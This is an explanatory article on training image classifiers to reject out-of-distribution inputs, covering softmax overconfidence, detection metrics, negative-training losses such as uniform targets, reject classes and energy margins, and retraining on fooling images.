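# Training classifiers to reject out-of-distribution inputs, and what it costs in accuracy

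## Why a classifier can be confident about meaningless inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or a number from 0 to 9 for a scan of a handwritten digit. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large sets of labelled examples. Their designers commonly assume that the inputs that arrive in use come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In practice any input can arrive, and a digit reader in a post office will eventually scan something like a coffee stain.

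An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as a coffee stain, comes from outside the distribution that a network learned to classify. Networks often give such inputs an ordinary label with high probability. One defence is negative training, which also trains the network on inputs that belong to none of its classes, so that it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes or to put these inputs in a class of their own. Whether this works, and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, depends partly on what causes the misplaced confidence.

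### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and horse, produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest probability is called the network's confidence, but it may be a poor guide to whether the label is right.

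During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower a penalty called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For the photograph above, the penalty is 0.07 if it shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog. Only a probability of 100% on the correct class makes the penalty zero, so training tends to keep widening the gaps between logits. Success is usually measured by clean accuracy, the share of in-distribution test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Neither cross-entropy nor clean accuracy involves any input outside the classes, so the network's output on a coffee stain is whatever the weights happen to produce.

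Softmax makes that output look more decisive than it should. The probabilities must add up to one, so with *K* classes the confidence can never fall below 1/*K*. A ten-class network reaches its floor of 10% only when all ten logits are equal, and that even split is the closest it can get to an output of "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example gives −6, −9 and −10, and the probability of cat is still 93.6%. Uniformly low logits might have indicated that the input resembles none of the classes, but the division in softmax removes that information.

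A softmax classifier rarely splits probability evenly among the classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that the exponential grows so fast that a small increase in a logit changes the probabilities a great deal. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits gives a split of about 95 to 5.

### What happens with pure noise

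Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported early measurements of the problem in an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and fed them 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, with each pixel drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. A maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) with a softmax output layer made this error on 98.35% of the noise images, and its average confidence on those errors was 92.8%.

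They then replaced the softmax with ten independent sigmoids. A sigmoid turns a single logit into a yes-or-no probability for its own class, regardless of the others, so all ten can be near zero at once, which means "none of these". The error rate with this new top layer fell to 68%, and the average confidence on the errors was 87.9%. Softmax accounts for a good part of the problem, but about two thirds of the noise images still produced a large logit for some digit, and rearranging the output layer will not prevent that.

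Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large logits to linearity. A linear model computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels, so its outputs become more extreme as the input moves further from the data. In a linear classifier without constant terms, doubling the input doubles every logit. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 8, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises from 93.6% to 99.7% although the input contains nothing new. Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions lies far from the data. Its typical length (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values) is 28, the same as for an entirely white image, while a digit has a smaller length because it is only a few bright strokes on black. Deep networks consist largely of linear or nearly linear pieces because such pieces are easy to train, and a later theorem makes the extrapolation argument exact for ReLU networks, a common type.

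The other measurements in the appendix fit this account fairly well. Softmax regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, made the error on 59.8% of the noise images, so the error doesn't require a deep network. An RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, made no errors. A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, made the error on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. The errors were unevenly spread across classes. Of the maxout network's mistaken digits, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s, while about half of the CIFAR-10 network's mistakes were frogs. Noise alone can therefore fool a network, without the elaborate search that produced the evolved "fooling images" of the same year.

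### Rejecting by threshold

A classifier that is confident on noise can still be used to detect it if it is usually more confident on real inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, still the standard baseline, relies on this difference. It rejects an input when an ordinary trained classifier's largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Their MNIST classifier gave Gaussian noise a mean confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, and the detector reached an AUROC of 90%.

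AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input. If a classifier gives two real digits confidences of 0.99 and 0.80, and two noise images 0.90 and 0.50, the digit has the higher confidence in three of the four digit-noise pairs (all but 0.80 against 0.90), so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a network can be very overconfident on noise and still have a high AUROC.

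A deployed system, however, needs an actual threshold. Suppose an animal classifier receives 1,000 animal photographs and 1,000 photographs of other things, with these invented results:

| Accept if confidence is at least | Animal photographs accepted | Other photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 950 | 400 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 50 |

A higher threshold rejects more of the other photographs, but also more of the animals. To compare detectors, researchers report FPR95, the error rate on one kind of input when the threshold correctly identifies 95% of the other. They disagree about which kind to call "positive", so the same detector can have two different FPR95 values on the same data. If in-distribution inputs are positive, the threshold must accept 95% of the animals. At that threshold, 0.60, the detector wrongly accepts 400 of the 1,000 other photographs, so FPR95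 is 40%. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold must reject 95% of the other photographs. That requires a threshold of 0.90, at which the detector wrongly rejects 300 of the 1,000 animals, so FPR95 is 30%.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, a central paper on negative training, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 measures how often ordinary inputs are wrongly flagged as OOD. Many others treat ordinary inputs as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that these are different metrics with the same name, and that some papers never state which they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the definitions without comment. AUROC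 is the same whichever kind of input is treated as positive.

But AUROC has a weakness too, because researchers usually compute it for one OOD dataset at a time, which in effect lets the threshold adapt to each. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied ODIN, a detector that refines the softmax baseline, to a CIFAR-10 classifier and set a single threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary images. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), 11.4% of those from LSUN (scenes), and 50.9% of those from SVHN (house numbers). Its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%, which most readers would consider good.

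### Near, far and merely blurred

OOD inputs differ greatly in how hard they are to recognise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines a distribution as OOD if, wherever it places substantial probability, the training distribution places almost none. A car, for example, is OOD for an animal classifier. The benchmark divides OOD test sets into far-OOD, which are very unlike the training data, and near-OOD, which resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and the near group contains photographs of objects from other classes, such as apples and bottles. For ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, content gives no clear dividing line, so the benchmark sorts the datasets by how hard they are to detect.

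For a standard ImageNet network, the softmax baseline scored an AUROC of 85.2% on far OOD and 76.0% on near OOD. But on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, the baseline did slightly worse on far OOD (77.8%) than on near OOD (80.3%). Detection also varies with the type of noise. A CIFAR-10 classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues tested separated Gaussian noise from photographs with an AUROC of 94.7%, but scored only 79.9% on Rademacher noise, in which every value is either plus or minus one.

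Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves their correct labels unchanged. For example, a blurry photo of a dog should still be labeled "dog", and Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution. However, the detector paper *DisCoPatch* (2025) lists corrupted ImageNet images as a kind of OOD input to detect. The choice matters because a system that rejects every blurry dog loses accuracy that its users may want. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected photographs to the in-distribution side of their ImageNet test, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most detectors, because the detectors reacted to unfamiliar appearance as well as unfamiliar content.

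Stronger classifiers have become better at rejecting easy out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but they still accept many of the hard ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a fish called the Denison barb labelled "electric ray". The threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so a detector that ignored its input would also accept 95% of the mislabelled ones. With the softmax baseline, eight pretrained classifiers accepted between 70.5% and 85.8% of them, and the best of 168 combinations of classifier and detector still accepted 64.4%. EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, accepted only 1.2% of a set of plant photographs when paired with the detector that suited it best, against 65.0% of the mislabelled images. Because results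 vary this much between test sets, a claim that a network "detects OOD inputs" is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were tested.

### Calibration and adversarial examples are different problems

Overconfidence on OOD inputs is a different problem from poor calibration. If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Hendrycks and colleagues note that work on calibration has usually assumed that test inputs come from the training distribution. A network could be perfectly calibrated on those inputs and still assign 99% confidence to noise. Temperature scaling, a popular way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out ordinary data. Dividing logits of 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence from 93.6% to 73.6%, but the same constant applies to photographs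 and noise, so it does little to tell them apart. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, temperature scaling raised the baseline's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 88.0% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial examples, the main subject of the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, are ordinary inputs with a small change chosen to cause a mistake. The paper's method shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the cross-entropy. In a linear model with *n* pixels and weights of average magnitude *m*, a shift of size ε moves the logit by ε*mn*. With 784 pixels, a shift of 0.25 and an average magnitude of 0.05, the logit moves by 9.8. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. On MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

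Linearity is the suspected cause of both adversarial examples and confident predictions on noise. The network should still label an adversarially altered 7 as a 7, but it should withhold a label from noise, which has no correct one. The two problems combine when someone adversarially alters an OOD input to raise the network's confidence. A network that handles plain noise well may fail on such an input.

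Training with cross-entropy on labelled data doesn't constrain the network's output on other kinds of input. To lower confidence on OOD inputs, some researchers add negative examples, such as noise or unrelated photographs, to the training data and specify what the network should output for them. Others change the architecture so that confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data, even if the network was never trained on anything like it.

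## What the network is told to output on a negative example

Negative training keeps the ordinary loss on labelled data and adds a second loss on the negative examples. The optimiser then lowers the total:

average loss on labelled examples + λ × average loss on negative examples

The first loss is normally cross-entropy. The second depends on what the designer wants the network to output when an input has no correct class, and researchers have tried several options. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the negative examples, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They chose these values using a separate set of outliers so that accuracy on ordinary data barely changed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses λ = 1, which in its set-up means that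 half of every training batch is noise.

If λ is too small, the network can still accept many OOD inputs. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with λ from 0.1 to 2 and set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. Averaged over several test sets, the networks accepted 52.4% of OOD inputs at λ = 0.1, 35.0% at λ = 1 and 33.3% at λ = 2. Most of the improvement came from easy inputs such as smoothed noise, whose acceptance rate fell from 56% to almost nothing between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. On CIFAR-10, the choice of λ made little difference.

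### Equal probability for every class

The most common target for a negative example is uniform, with probability 1/*K* for each of the *K* classes. The loss is the cross-entropy between that target and the network's output, which is the average of −log *p* over all *K* classes. Hendrycks and colleagues adopted this approach from earlier work by Kimin Lee and colleagues. If some classes are much more common than others, the target could be the class frequencies instead, but the uniform target worked well enough on the datasets Hendrycks and colleagues used.

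Take the three-class network from the previous section, with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, and suppose the input is a coffee stain. The three values of −log *p* are 0.07, 3.07 and 4.07, so the loss is 2.40. The lowest possible loss is log 3, or 1.10, which requires equal probabilities. To see how training gets there, write the loss as the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the average logit. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class *k* is then

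*p*ₖ − 1/*K*

For the coffee stain, this gives derivatives of 0.936 − 0.333 = 0.603 for cat, −0.287 for dog and −0.316 for horse. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. A step of size one, applied directly to the logits, changes them to 3.40, 1.29 and 0.32, and the probabilities become 85.7%, 10.4% and 3.9%. The three derivatives sum to zero, so the gaps between the logits shrink but their average stays the same. Real training adjusts the weights rather than the logits, and all inputs share those weights, so a step taken for a coffee stain also changes the output on cats.

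Hein and colleagues use a different loss, the logarithm of the largest probability, which has the same minimum. For the coffee stain, its derivatives are 0.064, −0.047 and −0.017, and a step of size one lowers the confidence only from 93.6% to 93.0%. These are the derivatives for a photograph labelled "cat" with the signs reversed, since one loss is log *p* for cat and the other is −log *p*. The gradient is therefore small when the network is very confident and large when its output is nearly even. With the uniform target, the gradient is largest on confident mistakes and shrinks to zero as the probabilities even out.

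### An extra class

A reject class is an extra output for "none of the classes", and negative examples serve as ordinary labelled examples of it. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trace the idea to a 1990 handwriting reader, in which Matan and colleagues added a constant term to the softmax denominator so that when all the logits were low, all the class probabilities were low too. Object detectors have long used a trained version, usually called a background class, to discard image patches that contain nothing of interest.

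If the coffee-stain network has a reject output that also starts at a logit of 0, the probabilities are 92.0% for cat, 4.6% for dog, and 1.7% each for horse and reject. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is *p* for the ordinary classes and *p* − 1 for the reject class, which here is −0.983. A step of size one raises the probability of rejection from 1.7% to 9.5% and lowers cat to 77.7%. It lowers the logits of all the real classes, whereas the uniform target raises the logits of the unlikely ones.

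A classifier with independent sigmoid outputs doesn't need an extra class for negative examples, because it can be trained to lower all its outputs on them. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier and raised its average AUROC from 88.8% to 97.1%, slightly below the result for softmax with the uniform target.

### Short feature vectors

The earlier layers of a network produce a list of numbers called the features, and the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them, usually plus a constant. Dhamija and colleagues noticed that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude than familiar ones, even without negative training. In a digit classifier, the average magnitude was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unfamiliar images. They set out to widen this difference.

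Their starting point is the uniform target, which they derived separately and call the Entropic Open-Set loss. If the last layer has no constants, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and every probability 1/*K*, so it minimises the loss. But it may not be the only minimum. A long feature vector also gives equal logits if it is perpendicular to the weights of every class, and a small disturbance could then tip it towards one of them. To exclude such solutions, the Objectosphere loss adds two terms:

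- on a negative example, λ times the squared length of the feature vector
- on a labelled example, λ times the squared shortfall if the vector is shorter than a chosen minimum, ξ

The first term makes a feature vector of length zero the only minimum for a negative example, and the second keeps ordinary inputs away from zero. In the digit experiment, the average length was 50.1 for digits and 1.5 for unfamiliar images with the uniform target alone, compared with 76.8 and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss. A detector can also use the length by multiplying it by the confidence before applying a threshold.

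The Objectosphere loss adds two numbers to tune, λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the negative classes and choosing the values with which the network best rejects the other half. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) describes a network that identifies 20 amino acids from the light they scatter. Compared with the uniform target alone, the Objectosphere loss cut inconclusive results by 89%, leaving 0.26% of the measurements of known substances undecided.

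### An energy gap

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that retains the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits:

*E* = −log(e^*l*₁ + … + e^*l*ₖ)

Low energy indicates a familiar input. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, and subtracting 10 from each raises the energy to 5.93. One experiment included a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number. Their confidences were 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

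Energy can replace confidence as the score for a network trained without negative examples. Liu and colleagues also use energy in training, with two margins. Their loss penalises a labelled example if its energy is above *m*ᵢₙ and a negative example if its energy is below *m*ₒᵤₜ, in both cases by the square of the distance to the margin. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were *m*ᵢₙ = −23 and *m*ₒᵤₜ = −5. Because squared energies can be large, Liu and colleagues set λ to only 0.1, so values of λ are not comparable between losses.

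Suppose the coffee stain again gives logits of 4, 1 and 0. Its energy of −4.07 is already above −5, so the penalty is zero, although the network assigns "cat" a probability of 93.6%. If all three logits were 6 higher, the probabilities would be the same, but the energy would be −10.07 and the penalty 25.7. This loss therefore doesn't require equal class probabilities on negative examples. A system trained with it has to reject inputs by their energy, because the class probabilities may still strongly favor "cat".

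The margins also don't limit how far energies can go beyond them. This matters little for separate photographs, but *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) describes a problem it causes in networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Some detectors for these networks spread each node's score to its neighbours, so an OOD node with extremely high energy can make the ordinary nodes around it look OOD, and an ordinary node with extremely low energy can make its OOD neighbours look ordinary.

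### When the two kinds of data overlap

In practice, ordinary and negative inputs overlap. A large collection of web photographs used as negative examples will include some cats, and a badly blurred photograph of a cat may look much like a badly blurred photograph of something else. The losses differ in what the network should ideally output for such inputs and in the risk of losing a correct label.

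Consider one such input, *x*. Let *q* be the share of its weighted appearances in training that come from the labelled data, which is

*q* = *p*ᵢₙ(*x*) / (*p*ᵢₙ(*x*) + λ*p*ₙₑ𝓰(*x*))

where *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₙₑ𝓰 are the densities of labelled and negative examples. When *x* appears with a label, let the label be class *k* with probability πₖ. Under the uniform target, both losses are cross-entropies, so their weighted sum is a cross-entropy against a blend of the two targets. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so the ideal probability of class *k* is

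*q*πₖ + (1 − *q*)/*K*

which is also a theorem in the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues. With ten classes, a probability of 0.9 for the right one and equal weighted densities (*q* = 0.5), the right class gets 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. Every class receives the same addition, so their order never changes. However many negative examples resemble this cat, "cat" stays on top as long as *q* is above zero, though a strict confidence threshold may still reject it.

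With a reject class, the blended target assigns *q*πₖ to each ordinary class *k* and 1 − *q* to the reject class. If *q* is 0.5 and πₖ is 0.9 for the cat class, the target is 0.45 for cat and 0.50 for reject, so a system that picks the class with the largest output rejects the cat.

At *q* = 0.5, the maximum log-confidence loss flattens the ideal output more than the uniform target does. The combined loss is then half the difference between the largest log-probability and the π-weighted average log-probability. An average can't exceed the largest value, so this difference is never negative, and an even output makes it zero. The ideal output is therefore 0.10 for every class, which carries no information about the label. Once labelled data predominate, the ideal output quickly favours the right class again. At *q* = 0.6 it gives that class 0.70, compared with 0.58 under the uniform target.

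For the energy margin, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal class probabilities are the πₖ, the same as they would be without negative examples. Only the energy depends on *q*, and it changes linearly from one margin to the other. With margins of −23 and −5, the energy at *q* = 0.5 is −14.

| Loss on negative examples | Right class | Each other class | Sign that the input may be OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
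| Uniform target | 0.50 | 0.056 | Lower confidence |
| Maximum log-confidence | 0.10 | 0.10 | Confidence at its floor |
| Reject class | 0.45 | 0.006 | Reject probability of 0.50 |
| Energy margin | 0.90 | 0.011 | Energy halfway between the margins |

The Objectosphere loss combines the uniform target with terms that depend on the length of the feature vector. On their own, those terms are smallest when that length is *q*ξ, which here is half the required minimum.

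Whether a reject class loses the label depends on how the system uses it. If the system ignores the reject output and takes the largest of the other ten, the answer is still "cat". If it takes the largest of all eleven, it rejects the image whenever 1 − *q* is greater than *q* times the largest πₖ. It therefore rejects the cat above at any *q* below 0.53. It rejects an ambiguous photograph, whose best class has a probability of only 0.5, at any *q* below 0.67, so it may do so even where labelled examples are almost twice as dense as weighted negative ones. This means that difficult ordinary images are rejected before easy ones. Raising λ also makes rejection more likely. In the cat example, doubling λ lowers *q* from 0.50 to 0.33, which makes the reject output 0.67 and the "cat" output 0.30.

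### Uniform target or reject class?

The strongest case for a reject class concerns inputs far from all the training data. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. Some regions extend to infinity. As an input moves outwards through one of these in a straight line, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the one that rises fastest eventually dominates. Suppose two logits are equal at the last negative example, but one rises faster by 0.01 per unit of distance. After 500 units the gap is 5, and with two classes the confidence is 99.3%.

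Far from the data, the network avoids extreme confidence in a single class only if at least two logits tie exactly for the fastest rise, and its output stays uniform only if all *K* tie. Training on negative examples near the data equalises the logits there but not their slopes, so such ties are very unlikely. A reject class needs only to have the steepest logit in each outer region. This condition is an inequality, which many settings of the weights satisfy, and the network would then reject faraway inputs with extreme confidence.

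Vernekar and colleagues tested this on points in a plane, with two classes centred 20 units apart and a ring of negative examples close around each. They drew test points from a square 100 units wide. The network with the uniform target was highly confident on many distant points, while the network with a reject class rejected the OOD test points. Results were similar when they changed the number of hidden units or the input dimension, and similar but less extreme with sigmoid units. When the negative examples came from the whole square, both methods worked and neither had a clear advantage. They give no guarantee that a reject class will end up with the steepest logit everywhere. Pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be infinitely far from the data, but a network can still become very confident within those bounds.

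On images, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues report that classifiers with a reject class detected OOD inputs less well than those trained towards a uniform target, even with a large set of outliers to train on, though they give no figures. Lee and colleagues had also found a reject class worse, using artificial negative examples. Vernekar and colleagues suspect this was because those examples did not surround the data.

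Dhamija and colleagues add an objection in principle. A reject class has its own weights in the last layer, so the network has to gather all negative examples, however varied, into one region of feature space. With an even output or short features, a negative example may share features with a real class as long as its response is weak. Their results support this only in part. They set each threshold so that the network accepted one unfamiliar image in 1,000, and counted how many ordinary images it both accepted and classified correctly:

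| Classifier and unfamiliar images | Reject class | Uniform target | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits; letters of the Devanagari script | 44.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 30.2% | 23.4% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10; unseen CIFAR-100 classes | 16.0% | 17.8% | 18.7% |

The uniform target did much better on Devanagari letters, slightly better on the unseen classes, and worse on house numbers, where its 29.5% was also worse than the result from ordinary training. Multiplying confidence by feature length raised the Objectosphere results on CIFAR-10 to 39.0% and 25.8%.

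Much of the disagreement may come from comparing different training recipes and scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, at their ideal outputs, these methods estimate the same two quantities: *q*, the probability that an input comes from the labelled data, and πₖ, the probability of each class if it does. The methods differ in how they combine the two into a score. The reject output and the energy each rank inputs by *q* alone, just as a binary classifier trained to separate ordinary from negative examples would. The confidence of a network with a uniform target depends on both *q* and the largest πₖ. The largest ordinary-class probability of a network with a reject class also depends on both, because it equals *q* times the largest πₖ.

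They trained the methods on the same negative images with the same architecture, and for the most part on the same schedule (the energy networks had only ten epochs of fine-tuning). The table gives the average share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones:

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Confidence | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Uniform target | Confidence | 15.2% | 35.0% |
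| Energy margin | Energy | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Reject class | Reject output | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Reject class | Largest ordinary class | 16.5% | 33.3% |

All the forms of negative training do much better than ordinary training, and the differences between them are small and vary by dataset. Over five combinations of ordinary and negative data, the uniform target averaged 19.5% and the reject class 19.3% or 19.6%, depending on the score. Liu and colleagues reported 3.3% for the energy margin on CIFAR-10, against 8.5% for the uniform target. That advantage disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues ran published networks of both kinds on their own test sets, where the energy margin scored 9.0% and the uniform target 8.3%.

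The choice of score matters more on individual test sets. With a reject class on CIFAR-10, the reject output let through 2.4% of house numbers, while the largest ordinary-class probability let through 7.5%. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the ordinary data, the reject output did worse, letting through 72.0% against 55.2%. An unfamiliar animal may look nothing like the negative examples and so get a low reject output, but the classifier may still spread its probability over several ordinary classes, and a score that includes πₖ takes that spread into account.

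Even with unlimited data, a uniform target can't separate an input that is equally likely to belong to any of the classes from one that belongs to none. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country, but the other is the same everywhere. If the photograph shows the common side and there are 20 equally likely countries, the best possible classifier gives each of them 5%. If the negative examples are poker chips, the uniform target for a chip is also 5% per country, so the coin and the chip get the same output. A reject class separates them, because its probability is close to zero for the coin and close to one for the chip.

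A separate yes-or-no output, trained alongside the ordinary classes, avoids the same confusion and can also learn from unlabelled ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by keeping the labels of only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. A network of this kind, scored by the product of *q* and the largest πₖ, accepted 29.7% of OOD inputs. A network trained with the uniform target, which could use only the labelled tenth, accepted 86.4%. For an unknown situation, they recommend either this design or a reject class, scored by that product, as the safest option.

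These equivalences hold only for ideal outputs, which real networks may approach very slowly, and only where there are training examples of some kind. Where both densities are zero, *q* is zero divided by zero, so there is no ideal output. The output then depends on how the network extrapolates, and Vernekar and colleagues analysed this case. A network with a reject class may extrapolate better, but under either target, negative examples that cover more of the input space reduce how much the network has to extrapolate.

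## Noise and fooling images as negative examples

Noise is the easiest source of negative examples, because a program can generate any amount of it and nobody has to check it for objects from the known classes. But the noise has to represent a very large space of images. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, calculates that there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of the size of an MNIST digit, and a network sees perhaps a few million negative examples during training. Its output on all the other images depends on what it learned from those few. It might learn to assign low confidence to every known class whenever it detects no familiar object, which is what the designer wants, or it might only learn to recognise one kind of noise.

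### Retraining on images that fooled the network

Random noise is unlikely to expose a network's worst weaknesses, so in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for them. The algorithm makes fooling images, which look like nothing in particular to a person but get a confident label from a classifier. For each class, it keeps the image to which the classifier has given the highest probability so far. It picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the classifier. The changed image replaces the kept image for any class in which it scores higher.

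In the retraining experiments, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) drew each image by computing the colour of every pixel from its coordinates, and the algorithm made random changes to this network rather than to the pixels. CPPN images often have regular features such as symmetry and repeated shapes. Within 200 generations, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94% classified these images with a median confidence of 99.99%. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 88.1% after 5,000 generations. Its median confidence on real ImageNet photographs was only 60.3%.

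An obvious remedy is to add a reject class and fill it with fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 of them to the 60,000 training digits as an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved 1,000 more images against the new network, added them to the training set, and trained another network. They repeated this until they had fifteen networks, including the original. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

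Training on fooling images didn't help. Images evolved against the second network had a median confidence of 97.4%. The median dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but from the eighth onwards it never fell below 98.6%. The networks did learn to reject fooling images from earlier rounds. The error rates imply that the fifteenth network misclassified only about two of the 2,300 held out for validation, but evolution still found new ones that it accepted with a median confidence of 99.2%.

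This result fits Nguyen and colleagues' general explanation of fooling images. A classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it labels "3" can be far larger than the region that real 3s occupy. A reject class takes over the parts of that region that contain its training examples, and the search for fooling images moves to a part that contains none.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with an extra class for fooling images cut median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The extra class contained 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as a typical class. Retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling. On MNIST, making the extra class larger than the others did not help.

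Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the two datasets differ because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. A CPPN can draw pale strokes on a black background, but it would have difficulty imitating the fine detail of a photograph. To see what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, they gave it 70 images from PicBreeder, a website where people breed CPPN images by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. These images show recognisable objects, and the network had never trained on CPPN images like them, but it still put 45 of the 70 in the fooling class.

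So the network had learned what CPPN images look like in general, whether or not they show anything. This makes it harder for a CPPN to fool the network, but it is only weak evidence that the network would resist other fooling images. Gradient ascent on the pixels to raise a class probability had also produced unrecognisable images that the original AlexNet labelled with 99.99% confidence, and those images don't look like CPPN images.

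### Smoothed noise, and the worst image near it

Hein and colleagues trained on noise designed to be harder to recognise. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and the other half by drawing every pixel value uniformly at random. They then blurred each image with a Gaussian filter, whose width varied from 1 to 2.5 pixels, and stretched the contrast so that the values again ran from 0 to 1. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph but unrelated in raw noise, so a network could reject raw noise by its graininess alone. Blurring largely removes this cue and leaves soft, shapeless blotches.

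The simpler of their two methods, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), trains on these images with the maximum log-confidence loss described in the previous section. But CEDA lowers confidence only at the sampled points, and covering the space between them might take too many samples.

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) replaces each noise image with the worst image nearby, meaning the one on which the network is most confident. The loss on negative examples becomes

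average over noise images *z* of [ maximum of log-confidence(*u*) over all images *u* within ε of *z* ]

where "within ε" means that no pixel of *u* differs from the same pixel of *z* by more than ε, which is 0.3 in the experiments. No formula gives this maximum, so the training program approximates it by a search:

1. Generate a noise image.
2. Compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's log-confidence.
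3. Move the pixels a short step (with a step size of 0.0075) in the direction that raises it.
4. If a pixel is now more than 0.3 from its starting value, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 40 steps, then train on the final image.

Forty steps of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, just enough to move a pixel from its starting value to the limit. Like the evolutionary experiments, ACET trains on images that fool the network, but it searches for new ones at every weight update, while the evolutionary experiments searched only after a network had finished training. The search makes ACET much slower than CEDA, because it adds 40 gradient computations for the noise images to each update.

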